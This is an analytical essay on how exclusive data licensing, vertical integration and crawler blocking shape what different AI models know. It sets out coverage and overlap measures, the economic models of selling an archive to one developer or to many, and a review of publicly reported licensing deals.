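# Exclusive data ownership and what different AI models know

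## How control of data can change what a model knows

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to a question or an instruction. Almost all the facts in its answers come from material that people wrote. Developers such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI gather this material from the open web, from publishers who license their archives for a fee, and in some cases from platforms they own. Most developers can crawl the open web, but the owner of an archive or platform decides who may use it.

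*The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) describes AI companies running short of public data and turning to private sources, in deals worth up to hundreds of millions of dollars. If each company ends up with archives that its rivals lack, their models may provide different information, and someone who consults only one model may miss what another could have supplied. How much the models differ depends on how the content reaches an answer, how its owner reserves it, and how much of it other sources repeat.

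### Training and retrieval

Content can reach a model's answer through training or through retrieval. The training corpus is all the text, images and other data from which a model learns. During training, software has the model predict passages of the corpus, compares each prediction with the real passage, and slightly adjusts the model's weights to bring the next prediction closer. The weights are long lists of numbers that determine the model's output. The model's knowledge of facts comes from these adjustments rather than from anyone entering them one at a time. For example, a model that has processed thousands of passages about Marie Curie will tend to complete a sentence about her Nobel Prizes correctly. Once training stops, the weights and the knowledge they hold stay the same until the developer trains the model further.

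Retrieval means looking up documents when a user asks a question, so that the answer can draw on content the model never trained on. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (2025) gives the example of a user asking which show won the award for outstanding drama at the 2024 Emmys. Anthropic's assistant Claude can write several search queries, send them to an outside search engine, retrieve the full text of the top articles from CBS, Billboard and others, and use that text to answer. Some developers instead build their own store of documents in advance. The original version of the technique searched a copy of Wikipedia split into chunks of 100 words.

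Training and retrieval both involve copying. A developer copies works to assemble a training corpus, and a retrieval system copies them into its database or copies a page when a user asks a question. Courts are still deciding when a developer needs permission for either use. An owner can permit one use without permitting the other.

In January 2025, the French developer Mistral AI signed a contract giving its assistant, Le Chat, access to the newswire of Agence France-Presse (AFP), as Mistral announced in *Purr-fectly informed* (2025). According to AFP's report in the International Business Times, *Mistral AI is a European competitor to American giants* (2025), Le Chat can search about 38 million articles going back to 1983, but Mistral may not train its models on them. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's founder, described the archive as "a module that connects to our system and can be disconnected"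 when the contract ends. If Mistral had trained a model on the archive, it would be much harder to remove from the model's weights.

Technical standards also distinguish between training a model on a work and giving it the work as input. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), a working draft on which the internet's main standards body has not yet reached consensus, defines "AI Training" as using a work to modify a generative model's learned parameters, and "AI Use" as giving the work to a model as input when the user did not supply it directly. A site can allow one and refuse the other. The *Really Simple Licensing (RSL) 1.0 Specification* (RSL Technical Steering Committee, 2025), which publishers and web companies edited together, has separate labels for training, input to a model, inclusion in an AI system's internal index, and ordinary search. Some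 developers also use separate crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, for different purposes. Mistral AI's *Mistral crawlers* lists one for training data, one for its search index, and one for pages needed to answer a user's question, so a site owner can block the first and admit the others.

*Layered Data, Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026), a working paper on competition in AI, finds that licences frequently bundle training, retrieval and live use in products. *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (The Media Copilot, 2026) reports that training is fading from licensing deals, but Google has reportedly asked publishers for broader permissions that would include it, according to *Google Looks To Reportedly Broaden Publisher Licensing Deals* (MediaPost, 2026). A reader who knows only that a developer has a deal with a publisher can therefore infer little about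 what the developer's model will know, or for how long.

### Three routes to reserved content

Economists call data nonrival because one developer can use an archive without leaving less of it for others. An archive becomes scarce only when someone restricts access to it, and there are three main ways to do that.

An exclusive licence lets only one developer use the content, for a stated purpose and period. A publisher could therefore sell exclusive training rights to one company and still sell retrieval rights to five. Exclusive licences appear to be uncommon. Radsch, who reviewed the public information on licensing deals, calls exclusivity extraordinarily rare, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas likewise find that most licences leave the owner free to sell to several buyers.

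A vertically integrated company, which owns both a data source and a model developer, needs no licence to train on that data. Google can train on videos uploaded to YouTube, and Microsoft owns LinkedIn and the code repository GitHub. Radsch compares Microsoft's position to holding a proprietary licence, and says the effect is to foreclose rival developers. In competition law, foreclosure means denying rivals an input, or worsening their terms for it, so that they compete less well. Because the data stays within one company, outsiders may have no price or contract to examine.

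Blocking can also create de facto exclusivity, where only one or a few developers can use content because others are blocked or cannot pay, even though no contract requires this. For example, a site owner may block every AI crawler that has no licence and offer the content to anyone who pays. If only one developer pays, that developer has the content to itself. If three large companies pay, a university laboratory or start-up that cannot afford a licence still goes without. Radsch uses a wider term, "functional exclusivity", which also covers licences that tie access to a particular company's cloud service, and deals that pay publishers partly in tools and credits, making it expensive for them to switch to another developer.

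Some ways of blocking crawlers are much stronger than others. A login page keeps a crawler out, while a line in robots.txt, the file in which a site posts instructions for crawlers, is only a request. Keller and Thomson state that the preferences in their vocabulary are not a security mechanism and that the recipient chooses whether to follow them. Such a request therefore withholds content only from developers who comply.

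A count of exclusive contracts alone will therefore understate how much content is reserved, perhaps by a lot. The legal form of the restriction hardly affects what a model knows, because a developer without access to an archive is in the same position however that access was blocked.

### Coverage, overlap and joint coverage

People who worry that private control of data will "narrow" what AI knows may mean that each model will know less than it might have, or that models will come to know different things, so that what a person learns depends on which model they use. These effects are separate and can move in opposite directions. Three models trained on the same small library would each know little, but they would all know the same things. If each were also trained on a different private archive, each would know more than before, but their knowledge would no longer be the same.

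Three measures distinguish the effects. F is a fixed set of facts, and K₁, K₂ and so on are the subsets of F that model 1, model 2 and so on can supply. |K₁| is the number of facts in K₁, K₁ ∩ K₂ is the set of facts in both K₁ and K₂, and K₁ ∪ K₂ is the set of facts in at least one of them.

- Coverage of model i = |Kᵢ| / |F|, the share of the facts that one model can supply.
- Overlap of models i and j = |Kᵢ ∩ Kⱼ| / |Kᵢ ∪ Kⱼ|, the facts both know divided by the facts that at least one of them knows.
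- Joint coverage of n models = |K₁ ∪ K₂ ∪ … ∪ Kₙ| / |F|, the share of the facts that at least one available model can supply.

A model working from its weights alone will have lower coverage than the same model with a search tool, so a comparison between two models is meaningful only if both work under the same condition. A lasting difference in what two models can supply is a knowledge asymmetry. Training tends to produce lasting differences, while a difference that depends on retrieval lasts as long as the model has access to the data.

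### An example with 100 facts

Suppose there are 100 facts. The open web holds 60 of them and four private archives hold 10 each, with no fact in more than one place. Three developers each buy exclusive access to a different archive, and nobody buys the fourth. Assume for now that a model learns everything its developer has access to.

Each model then covers 60 + 10 = 70 facts. Any two models share the 60 facts from the open web and together cover 80, so their overlap is 60/80, or 0.75. All three together cover 60 + 30 = 90 facts, and no model covers the 10 facts in the unsold archive.

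Now suppose that half of each archive's facts also appear on the open web, because other outlets reported the same events. The open web then holds 60 + 20 = 80 facts, and each archive adds only 5 of its own. Under the same contracts, coverage rises to 85, overlap to 80/90 (about 0.89) and joint coverage to 95.

A comparison with other arrangements shows what exclusivity itself contributes.

| Arrangement for the three models | Coverage of each | Overlap of any two | Joint coverage | Coverage, half repeated | Overlap, half repeated | Joint coverage, half repeated |
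|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No archive sold to anyone | 60 | 60/60 | 60 | 80 | 80/80 | 80 |
| Three archives sold, each to one model only | 70 | 60/80 | 90 | 85 | 80/90 | 95 |
| The same three archives sold to all three models | 90 | 90/90 | 90 | 95 | 95/95 | 95 |
| All four archives sold to all three models | 100 | 100/100 | 100 | 100 | 100/100 | 100 |

Exclusivity is what separates the second row from the third. It takes each model from 90 facts down to 70 and makes the models differ, yet joint coverage stays at 90, since every archive that sold still reaches somebody. The missing 10 facts are the fault of the unsold archive. So in this example exclusive contracts cost the user of any single model a great deal and cost the patient person who consults all three nothing but time. (That person also has to know that asking a second model is worth the trouble, which is not obvious when the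 first one has given a fluent answer.)

The effect of exclusivity also depends on the alternative. Exclusive deals lower coverage from 90 to 70 if the alternative is open licences, but raise it from 60 to 70 if the alternative is that no archive sells. Some disagreements about exclusive deals arise only because people are comparing them with different alternatives.

If the open web repeats a share r of each archive's facts, then under the exclusive contracts each model covers 70 + 30r facts, any two models overlap by (60 + 40r)/(80 + 20r), and the models together cover 90 + 10r facts. Each model covers 20(1 − r) fewer facts than it would if the same three archives were sold to everyone. This loss is 20 facts when the open web repeats nothing, 10 when it repeats half, and zero when it repeats everything.

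In practice, r surely varies enormously by subject. Copyright protects a reporter's wording but not the facts, so when one newspaper breaks a national story, the rest carry it within hours. Few outlets repeat a county court report or the answer to an obscure question on a specialist forum. An average over all facts can hide this variation. If F contains only the ten facts in one archive and half of them are repeated elsewhere, the licensed developer's model will cover all ten and the other models will cover five. A specialist in that field would notice the gap at once, but it would barely change the models' scores on a general test.

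The archives might also be divided unequally. If a single developer bought all four, with nothing repeated, its model would cover 100 facts and the other two models 60 each. Together, the three models would cover every fact, but users of the other two would be no better off than if no archive had been sold.

### Facts in the corpus that a model does not learn

Although the example equated access with knowledge, a model may not know a fact that was in its training corpus, because models learn a fact more reliably when the corpus mentions it often. With retrieval, access is roughly equivalent to knowledge, provided the search finds the document.

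Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, without any lookup. Some topics had millions of published works behind them and some fewer than 50. The researchers then checked almost 9,000 references against bibliographic databases. For 16 models of known size they fitted the equation

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

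where P is the number of weights in the model, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic (a stand-in for how often the corpus deals with it), α, β and γ are fitted constants, and σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. Size and topic frequency alone accounted for 60% of the variation in quality. The proposed explanation is that a network stores more concepts than it has separate room for, so that they interfere with one another. Frequent mention strengthens the signal of a concept, a larger network lowers the interference, and the model recalls the concept when the signal wins.

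The evidence is about topics more than single facts because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, S mixes the repetition of one fact with the number of facts on a subject. In *LMEnt* (2025), researchers tested a model with a billion weights at intervals during its training and concluded that frequency alone did not determine which facts it learned and which it forgot; when a fact first appeared may also matter. Still, the general difficulty with rare facts is well established. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, a survey by Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026), reports persistent failures on rarely mentioned and specialised knowledge even as larger scale has improved average performance.

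This matters for exclusive archives because facts held by only one archive are rare almost by definition. Suppose that each model in the example learns all 60 facts from the open web but only 4 of the 10 in its own archive. Each model's coverage is then 64 instead of 70, overlap is 60/68, and joint coverage falls from 90 to 72. An exclusive training licence would make the models differ less than the contract suggests, and most of the archive's unique facts would be in no model. A retrieval licence for the same archive could give the model access to all ten.

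Repetition can also help when the open web already carries a fact. Further mentions in a licensed archive may allow a model, particularly a small one, to learn the fact despite the interference. An archive that looks redundant can therefore still add to what a model reliably knows, and the formula in r will understate its value for training.

### Epistemic diversity

Coverage measures how many of a set of facts a model knows. Epistemic diversity is the range of distinct claims, explanations or viewpoints that a model, or a group of models, gives its users. It matters for the many questions that have more than one good answer.

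Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, trace the idea to several arguments in social epistemology, the branch of philosophy that studies how groups of people come to know things. Helen Longino held that a community whose members respond to one another's criticism can correct distortions that no individual would notice. Kevin Zollman argued that a scientific community that agrees too quickly can settle on the inferior theory, and that it does better in the long run if disagreement lasts for a while. Lu Hong and Scott Page argued that under certain conditions a varied group of problem solvers outperforms a group of the most able ones. These claims are about communities, so they apply most naturally to the whole population of models and the people who use them.

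Kirsten and colleagues define a system's "epistemic coverage" as the portion of A, the set of valid answers to a question, that appears in A′, the set of answers the system gives. Coverage is narrow when |A ∩ A′| falls below a threshold τ that depends on the purpose. For example, mathematicians have at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many prime numbers, so a model that always gives Euclid's is correct but has narrow coverage. That is often fine, since a user who wants one proof gets one, but it is a problem when a student would have learned more from a second method or when millions of people all receive the same example.

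Kirsten and colleagues distinguish two kinds of diversity in a single model. Accessible diversity is the range of answers the model gives under ordinary prompting. Latent diversity is the range it gives when someone keeps asking for a new answer and rules out the earlier ones. For a group of models, diversity is the range of all their answers combined. A group can be more diverse than any of its members if the members favour different answers, and the researchers found that they do.

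Those differences alone do not show that the models learned from different data, because two models with identical corpora can answer differently if their developers fine-tuned them differently. Models with quite separate archives can also give the same answer, such as naming Einstein when asked for a famous physicist. To attribute a difference to exclusive data, a researcher has to show that one model had access to the relevant content, that the other did not, and that their answers differ on exactly that content.

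## Economic theory: when a data owner sells to one developer and when to many

Jones and Tonetti argue in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (2020) that society may gain a great deal when many firms use the same data, because data is nonrival. But a firm may refuse to share its data because a rival could learn from it and take the firm's customers. Economists studied the same choice for patents in the 1980s, and their reasoning gives a fairly simple rule for when an archive's owner will sell to one AI developer and when to several.

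### What exclusion wastes

In the 2019 working-paper version, Jones and Tonetti give the example of software that diagnoses skin cancer from labelled images. A program trained only on one hospital network's patients learns from a small sample, and every program would improve if all developers could use all the images. Even so, an individual hospital may not profit from selling its images to every developer.

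A short equation gives a sense of the size of the gain. Suppose N firms each sell Y units of a product, and each sale generates one piece of data. The data that one firm can use is

D = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N]Y

where x is the share of its own data that the firm may use, x̃ is the share of other firms' data that it may use, and α is the weight of its own data relative to theirs. Take ten firms, equal weights (α = 0.5) and full use of one's own data. A firm with no access to the others' data has D = 0.5Y. With full access it has D = 5.5Y, eleven times as much.

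This model fits publishing only loosely. It treats data as a free by-product of sales, as when a car records each mile it drives. A newspaper has to pay reporters, and money from an exclusive deal might pay for more reporting. Exclusivity covers some costs even for by-product data. In *Consumers should own their data*, Jones and Tonetti accept that Tesla's cars would cost more if the company lost its exclusive rights to driving data. They also assume that consumers cannot commit to selling their data to only one firm, whereas a publisher can make that commitment in a contract, at least for content that nobody else can supply.

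### The owner's choice between one buyer and two

Consider an independent owner with one archive and two rival developers. Let π(1,0) be a developer's profit, before any licence fee, when only it has the archive. Let π(0,1) be its profit when only its rival has the archive, and π(1,1) its profit when both do.

Suppose the owner auctions a single exclusive licence. The developer that loses the auction then faces a rival that has the archive, so each developer will bid up to π(1,0) − π(0,1). Now suppose the owner offers a licence to both. Each developer expects the other to buy, so refusing would leave it with π(0,1), and it will pay up to π(1,1) − π(0,1). Two such licences earn 2[π(1,1) − π(0,1)]. Exclusivity therefore pays only if

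π(1,0) − π(0,1) > 2[π(1,1) − π(0,1)]

which simplifies to

π(1,0) + π(0,1) > 2π(1,1).

The left side is the two developers' combined profit before fees when one has the archive, and the right side is the same total when both have it. Under either arrangement, each developer keeps π(0,1) after paying its fee and the owner collects the rest, so the owner chooses the arrangement with the higher combined profit.

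| π(1,0) | π(0,1) | π(1,1) | One exclusive licence earns | Two ordinary licences earn | Owner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 − 4 = 6 | 2 × (6 − 4) = 4 | Exclusive |
| 8 | 5 | 7 | 8 − 5 = 3 | 2 × (7 − 5) = 4 | Ordinary |

In the first case, two developers with the same improved product compete away most of the archive's value. In the second, they keep most of it, perhaps because they serve somewhat different customers.

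Part of an exclusive fee pays for keeping the archive away from the rival. Suppose that in the first case each developer would earn 5 if neither had the archive. The winning bid of 6 then consists of 5 for the profit the archive adds and 1 for the loss the winner would suffer if its rival got the archive instead. After the auction each developer has 4, so both are worse off than if the archive had never been for sale.

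This analysis comes from the literature on patents. In *How to License Intangible Property*, Katz and Shapiro (1986) studied a research lab that sells an innovation to competing firms. They showed that what one firm will pay depends on which others buy, so an ordinary posted price does not earn the lab the most, and found that the lab typically has too little incentive to spread the innovation. Under the pricing rule used above, which Creane sets out in *Socially excessive dissemination of patent licenses*, the lab auctions licences if some firms will go without and sets a fixed price if every firm will get one.

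The condition leaves out users of the AI models. When competition passes an archive's benefits on to them, through lower prices or better free answers, π(1,1) falls and the owner has more reason to sell to only one developer. Owners may therefore be most inclined to sell exclusively when users would gain most from many developers having the data.

Creane shows that a lab can also sell too many licences. Each firm pays partly for the business it will take from its rivals, which adds nothing to society's wealth. If each firm also bears a fixed cost to put the innovation to use, the lab can profit from selling several licences when society would be better off with none. This might happen with an archive that mostly repeats the open web, since every buyer would have to clean and test the same text for little benefit.

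### Which archives meet the condition

In the economic model that Creane uses, competing firms choose how much to sell and the innovation lowers the cost of each unit from C_H to C_L. Let d = C_H − C_L be the saving and a = 1 − C_H the gap between the most that any customer would pay and the old cost. With two firms, the formulas give

π(1,0) = (a + 2d)²/9, π(0,1) = (a − d)²/9, π(1,1) = (a + d)²/9

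and the exclusivity condition becomes d > 2a/3. An owner sells a small improvement to both firms and a large one to only one. An archive raises quality more than it cuts costs, but in this set-up an improvement that customers value at d per unit has the same effect as a saving of d.

*On the Licensing of Innovations* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) reached a similar result for two firms that both make the product. A firm with a major innovation does not license it to the other, while equally efficient firms tend to license minor innovations.

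For AI, this suggests that exclusive licences will tend to cover the archives that would improve a model most. If the open web already repeats most of an archive's facts, the archive improves a model only slightly, and its owner earns more from non-exclusive licences. So although exclusive licences appear to be uncommon, theory gives no reason to assume that the few that exist are unimportant.

An owner's choice also depends on whether developers can find a substitute for its archive. In *Licensing the Market for Technology*, Arora and Fosfuri (1999) drop the assumption of a single owner and find that competition among owners leads them to license. Each grants fewer licences when the products are more distinct. If five news agencies cover the same elections, a developer refused by one can go to another, so exclusive rights to any one of the five are worth little. The owner of the only full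 set of a country's court reports is in a stronger position.

Economists have also studied brokers who sell data about customers, with conflicting results. Montes, Sand-Zantman and Valletti (2017), in *The value of personal information in markets with endogenous privacy*, find that the broker does best by selling to only one of two competitors, because each bidder then has more to gain or lose. In Clavorà Braulin and Valletti (2016), *Selling customer information to competing firms*, selling to both could produce the best outcome for society, but the broker never does so. In *Selling Strategic Information in Digital Competitive Markets*, by contrast, the broker sells to both firms but withholds part of the information so that they compete less fiercely. All three papers concern data that firms use to charge different customers different prices. Sharing such data can set off a price war, while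 sharing a news archive improves both developers' products, so the results favouring exclusivity may well overstate the case for it in AI.

In a doctoral thesis, Clavorà Braulin finds that a data broker with full information on two aspects of each customer sells to both of two competing firms, but gives each firm information on a different aspect. A publisher could similarly license its science magazines to one developer and its legal archive to another. The developers' models would then learn different things, even though the publisher might truthfully describe itself as open to all developers.

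### An owner that has its own model

Now suppose the owner of the archive is one of the two developers. If it keeps the archive to itself, it earns π(1,0). If it licenses the archive to its rival, it earns π(1,1) from its own model plus a fee of at most π(1,1) − π(0,1). It keeps the archive when

π(1,0) > π(1,1) + [π(1,1) − π(0,1)]

which rearranges to the same condition as before. With profits of 10, 4 and 6, the owner earns 10 by keeping the archive and 6 + 2 = 8 by licensing it. With 8, 5 and 7, it earns 8 by keeping it and 7 + 2 = 9 by licensing it. Ownership alone therefore changes nothing, provided the owner can charge the rival's full gain.

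In practice the owner often cannot capture all of that gain. Suppose bargaining gives it only a share θ. In the second case, licensing then brings in 7 + 2θ, which is more than 8 only if θ is more than one half. An independent owner with the same bargaining weakness would get 3θ from selling to one developer and 4θ from selling to both, so it would still sell to both. A rival that cannot judge an archive before training on it will probably offer less than the archive's full value, which lowers θ and makes the integrated owner more likely to refuse.

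Adding a third developer also breaks the equivalence. Suppose a developer with sole access earns 12 and the other two earn 6 each. If two have access, they earn 7 each and the third earns 3. If all three have access, each earns 5. An independent owner earns 12 − 6 = 6 from one licence, 2 × (7 − 3) = 8 from two, and 3 × (5 − 3) = 6 from three, so it sells two. An owner with its own model earns 12 by keeping the data to itself, 7 + 4 = 11 by licensing one rival, and 5 + 2 + 2 = 9 by licensing both, so it sells none. A licensee pays partly to take business from other developers, and the integrated owner is one of those developers. Creane likewise finds that a venture controlled by the competing firms sells fewer licences than an independent lab, and Katz and Shapiro's 1986 paper finds that larger ventures are more likely to restrict an innovation.

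The profits in these examples must also include those from every business the archive affects. Radsch points out that Google has more than 500 million users on each of 15 platforms and can use data from one to improve the others. If such a company sold a licence that strengthened a rival's assistant, it might also lose search or advertising revenue, and a rival too small to compete in those markets could not offer enough to make up for the loss.

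### Whether deals entrench the largest developers

Several scholars argue that licensing is already closing the market to newcomers. García, writing in the competition-policy publication ProMarket, calls the archives that large developers have licensed "data moats". García adds that a company owning both content and an AI model can enter a loop in which exclusive content attracts users, their behaviour generates data, and the data improves the model, which attracts more users. A start-up can neither pay nine-figure fees nor offer publishers early access to its tools.

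García describes OpenAI's agreements with Reddit, the Associated Press and News Corp as exclusive. This is a weak basis for an argument, because Radsch reports that Reddit sold access to both Google and OpenAI. Radsch is critical of the largest companies but still concludes that third-party data is unlikely to determine which companies can compete if licences stay non-exclusive.

Peukert, writing in the same ProMarket series, argues that access to a large archive can be exclusive in practice even when the contract allows other buyers, because negotiating, auditing and integrating the archive requires specialised staff and capital.

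A simple example supports Peukert. Suppose an archive is worth 100 to each of two large developers and 5 to each of ten start-ups, and ignore how one purchase affects the value of another. If the owner must set a single price, it earns 2 × 100 = 200 at a price of 100, but only 12 × 5 = 60 at a price of 5. It will charge 100, and no start-up will buy, even though the owner has no wish to exclude anyone. If the owner could charge each buyer a different price, it would earn 250 and serve everyone, unless each extra contract cost more than 5 to negotiate.

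In *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry?*, Abbott and Marar take the opposing view that data is an ordinary cost of doing business. They argue that an entry cost is a barrier only if consumers would be better off under a policy meant to remove it. They note that independent developers have raised enough capital to buy data. By March 2024, Anthropic had raised $5 billion and Mistral AI had raised $553 million. By November 2024, seventeen laboratories had models that outperformed GPT-4, which had been well ahead about a year earlier. Developers can also use open datasets, data brokers and synthetic data, meaning training material that software generates. Abbott and Marar add that data owners have an incentive to sell to both large and small firms.

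There is strong evidence that a developer can enter the market with a competitive model without any one publisher's archive. Good substitutes lower the value of exclusive access, so the condition for an exclusive sale is less likely to hold. But an owner has an incentive to sell to everyone only when 2π(1,1) exceeds π(1,0) + π(0,1), and that incentive extends to small firms only when the owner can offer them a lower price at little expense. A missing specialist archive also barely changes general test scores, as the example with 100 facts showed. Synthetic data would not fill such a gap, because software cannot generate a medical case report's findings if neither it nor its sources contain them.

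Barnett (2026), in *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem*, finds that developers usually work with several large technology platforms at once, which lowers the risk that any platform shuts out its rivals. Those partnerships supply money and computing power, so they show that non-exclusive dealing is common in the industry, but not that archives are available on equal terms. Barnett sees a bigger danger in weak copyright and argues that stronger rights would let a licensing market develop. That seems right, since owners can't sell licenses to data that anyone may take for free, but stronger rights would also let more owners deny access to their data. Each of those owners would then have to choose between selling to one buyer and selling to many.

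### How payment affects the supply of content

The discussion so far has assumed that the archive already exists and its owner only has to decide whom to sell it to. Three recent economic models are about how payment changes what creators produce or share. Each has a single AI buyer, so they can't be used to determine when exclusivity is profitable.

*Data Sharing with a Generative AI Competitor* (Taitler, Madmon and colleagues, 2025) models a content company that competes for users with an AI company. The content company chooses what fraction α of its data to share, and the AI company then chooses an amount x of data to buy from outside experts. The content company keeps a fraction (1 − α)(1 − x) of the users. In the paper's worked example, each company earns 1 if it attracts all the users, expert data costs 0.32 per unit, and the content company *pays* 0.1 for each unit it shares.

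If the content company shares nothing, the AI company buys a complete dataset from experts and takes every user. The content company does better by sharing 68% of its data, just enough to make buying from experts no longer worthwhile. It keeps 32% of the users and earns 0.32 − 0.068 = 0.252, while the AI company earns 0.748 instead of 0.68. Both companies gain, but the AI model ends up with 68% of the data that users want instead of all of it. A licensing deal can therefore reduce what a model knows by removing the AI company's reason to buy data elsewhere. This result assumes that experts can fully replace the content company's data, which is unrealistic for an archive of original reporting and more plausible for, say, programming tutorials.

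Dai, Farboodi and colleagues (2026), in *Market Design for AI*, study creators who decide how much effort to put into their work. Suppose an original creator's effort h adds h to the value of the AI model and costs the creator ch²/2. The best effort for society maximises h − ch²/2, which gives h = 1/c. To obtain effort h, the AI company has to pay ch per unit, or ch² in total, so it maximises h − ch² and chooses h = 1/(2c), half the ideal amount. The company stops there because paying a higher price for extra effort also raises the price of all the effort it was already buying.

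Creators whose work resembles everyone else's put in more than half the effort that would be best for society, and about 79% of it in a large market made up entirely of such creators. Original creators fall further short of that level, which Dai and colleagues call an "originality penalty", though they do not necessarily receive a lower price. If original creators leave the market, the AI model's accuracy cannot rise above a fixed ceiling, even with an unlimited supply of similar content, because the remaining creators rely on AI themselves and share its errors. Competition among several buyers should raise the price and shrink the penalty, and an exclusive auction might too, but Dai and colleagues do not test either.

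Paying for training data can also hurt consumers. Luo, Manzoor and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement*, analyse a platform, much like a stock-photo site, that sells both human work and the output of an AI model trained on it. Without payment for training data, the platform has to leave the weaker of two creators enough sales to stay, or it loses that creator's data. If it pays for data, the platform can raise the price of human work and let the weaker creator's sales fall to zero, because the data payments keep the creator on the site. Creators gain and total welfare rises, but consumers lose. The AI model trains on the same content and has the same quality with or without the payments.

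### Standard licences open to every developer

García and Peukert both want the law to guarantee access on standard terms. García would allow exclusive deals for a limited time, perhaps six months, after which any developer could use the content at a rate fixed by statute. The rate would be somewhat unattractive to owners, to encourage them to negotiate ordinary licences. Peukert would have a public authority or collecting society issue one blanket licence for copyrighted web material, with a regulated fee and the same terms for all qualified developers.

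García's rule addresses the first case in the table, in which the owner earns 6 from exclusivity and 4 from ordinary licences. Its effect would depend on how the developer uses the content. Six months matters little for training on a historical archive but covers most of the useful life of breaking news in a retrieval system. The rule would not help start-ups that cannot afford an ordinary licence, because it applies only to exclusive deals. Peukert's blanket licence would be available to them, but a regulator would have to set a price for very different kinds of content. Abbott and Marar object that forcing companies to share data would discourage them from building the services that produce it, and that existing antitrust law can deal with harmful exclusive contracts. García replies that such antitrust cases end long after the market has settled.

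Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for many creators at once, as music rights societies do. It would charge the AI company a price per unit plus a lump sum, and divide the money so that original work earned its full value. They show that this restores creators' effort to the ideal level if the intermediary knows everything about them, and they present it as a benchmark rather than a finished policy. With several developers bidding, the intermediary could have an incentive to sell exclusively. If it controlled every archive in a field, developers would have no substitutes, and a bundle without substitutes is the kind of large improvement that earns the most when sold to one buyer. A duty to sell to everyone on equal terms, as in Peukert's plan, would remove that incentive.

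A narrower approach would reserve a compulsory standard licence for content that is valuable for training, that its owner would rationally withdraw if unpaid, and that voluntary bargaining has failed to secure. When a site closes or moves behind a paywall that no developer pays for, joint coverage falls, as it did when the archive went unsold in the example with 100 facts. Government publications and most academic research would not qualify, because they will stay open anyway. A small specialist forum that loses its visitors to AI answers might qualify, because it has no other income and no staff to negotiate with developers. A regulator would have to identify such sites while they were still running, which would be difficult.

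## The record of deals and blocked sites

Theory predicts that an owner will sell an archive to many developers if it improves their models slightly, and to only one if it improves them a great deal. The public record allows only a partial test of this, because companies keep many deals private. In the announced deals, nearly every owner has kept the right to sell to other developers. Developers still end up with different content, because some can't pay, owners sell different parts of an archive to different buyers, and sites allow some crawlers and block others.

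### What the deal trackers count

Rob Kelly, who used to run content licensing at the magazine publisher CMP Media, has kept a spreadsheet of AI licensing deals since January 2023. The June update, Media and the Machine's *AI Content Licensing Deals* (2026), covers 91 deals that companies had announced or journalists had reported. By September Kelly had logged 99, according to The Media Copilot.

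OpenAI signed 24 of the 91 deals, almost twice as many as Microsoft or Meta. News organisations were the sellers in 48, compared with 16 for music and audio and 12 for images and video. Other outlets repeat national news quickly, so a developer that licenses it is probably paying more for speed, dependable text and protection from a lawsuit than for facts its rivals lack.

The yearly total rose from 12 deals in 2023 to 28 in 2024 and dipped in 2025, and Kelly projects 36 for 2026. Deals with live access or attribution rose from 2 to 11 to 18 over the same three years, with 34 projected for 2026. One contract can cover both these uses and training, so their growth does not mean that training licences are dying out. Kelly told The Media Copilot that training was still the emphasis in roughly 40 to 50 percent of deals. The vast majority of deals announced in 2024 included training, but a deal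 can include training without emphasising it, so the decline may be smaller than it looks.

Media and the Machine's *The 7 Deal Points of AI Content Licensing Agreements* describes two deals that cover different uses of content. Wiley, an academic publisher, received $23 million for a one-time transfer of previously published books for training. The Washington Post's agreement with OpenAI covers summaries, quotations and links in ChatGPT, and the announcement does not mention training.

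Fixed-term contracts are fairly short. The Associated Press (AP) signed with OpenAI for two years, Reddit with Google for two and a half, News Corp with OpenAI for five and Shutterstock with OpenAI for six. If two assistants differ because of live access, that difference could therefore disappear or reverse within a few years.

### What the trackers miss

Kelly quotes JC Cangilla, who formerly negotiated content deals for Meta, as saying there could be 50 to 100 private deals for every public one. With 91 public deals, that would mean 4,550 to 9,100 private ones. This is one insider's guess and may be far off, but even a tenth as many private deals would be at least five times the number of public ones.

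Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe public data transactions as representative, but they acknowledge that most transactions are private, so it is hard to see how anyone could know whether the public ones are typical.

Few exclusive deals are publicly known, but this is weak evidence about how many have been made privately. A listed publisher may raise its share price by announcing a deal. The seller of a niche dataset has less to gain from an announcement, and its buyer may prefer that rivals not hear of it. Archives that greatly improve a model are the most likely to be sold exclusively, and developers also have the most reason to keep those purchases secret.

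Even the public deals are hard to count. Kelly wrote in June that Anthropic had never disclosed a licensing deal, but Oderinwale and Kazlauskas list Anthropic among the buyers of Wiley's scientific content. Tobitt (2026) reports in *Who's suing AI and who's signing* that Google's first AI agreements with news publishers, announced in December 2025, build on existing commercial partnerships and do not mention licensing. Whether to count them as licences is a matter of judgement.

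Content trackers can also overlook material that developers pay people to create. Mercor, which connects AI laboratories with experts who write specialised training data, had annual revenue of about $450 million, compared with the $60 million a year that Google reportedly pays Reddit. Mercor works for several laboratories, and Oderinwale and Kazlauskas mark it as non-exclusive. But the experts write to one buyer's specification, so each laboratory gets text that no rival has, unless Mercor may resell it. This commissioned text could well be a larger source of exclusive training data than all the publishers' archives combined, though the contracts are private.

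### How often exclusivity appears

Kelly calls non-exclusive terms the norm and reports them in deals with Shutterstock, Reddit, Axel Springer, AP and Informa. Informa's subsidiary Taylor & Francis licensed academic work to Microsoft. The Atlantic can also sublicense its content to other developers through ProRata, a company that sells access on publishers' behalf.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas include a column for exclusivity in their table of 24 deals. They mark News Corp's 2024 licence to OpenAI as exclusive. They do the same for the sale of 49% of the data-labelling company Scale AI and for Salesforce's purchase of the software company Informatica, neither of which is a content licence.

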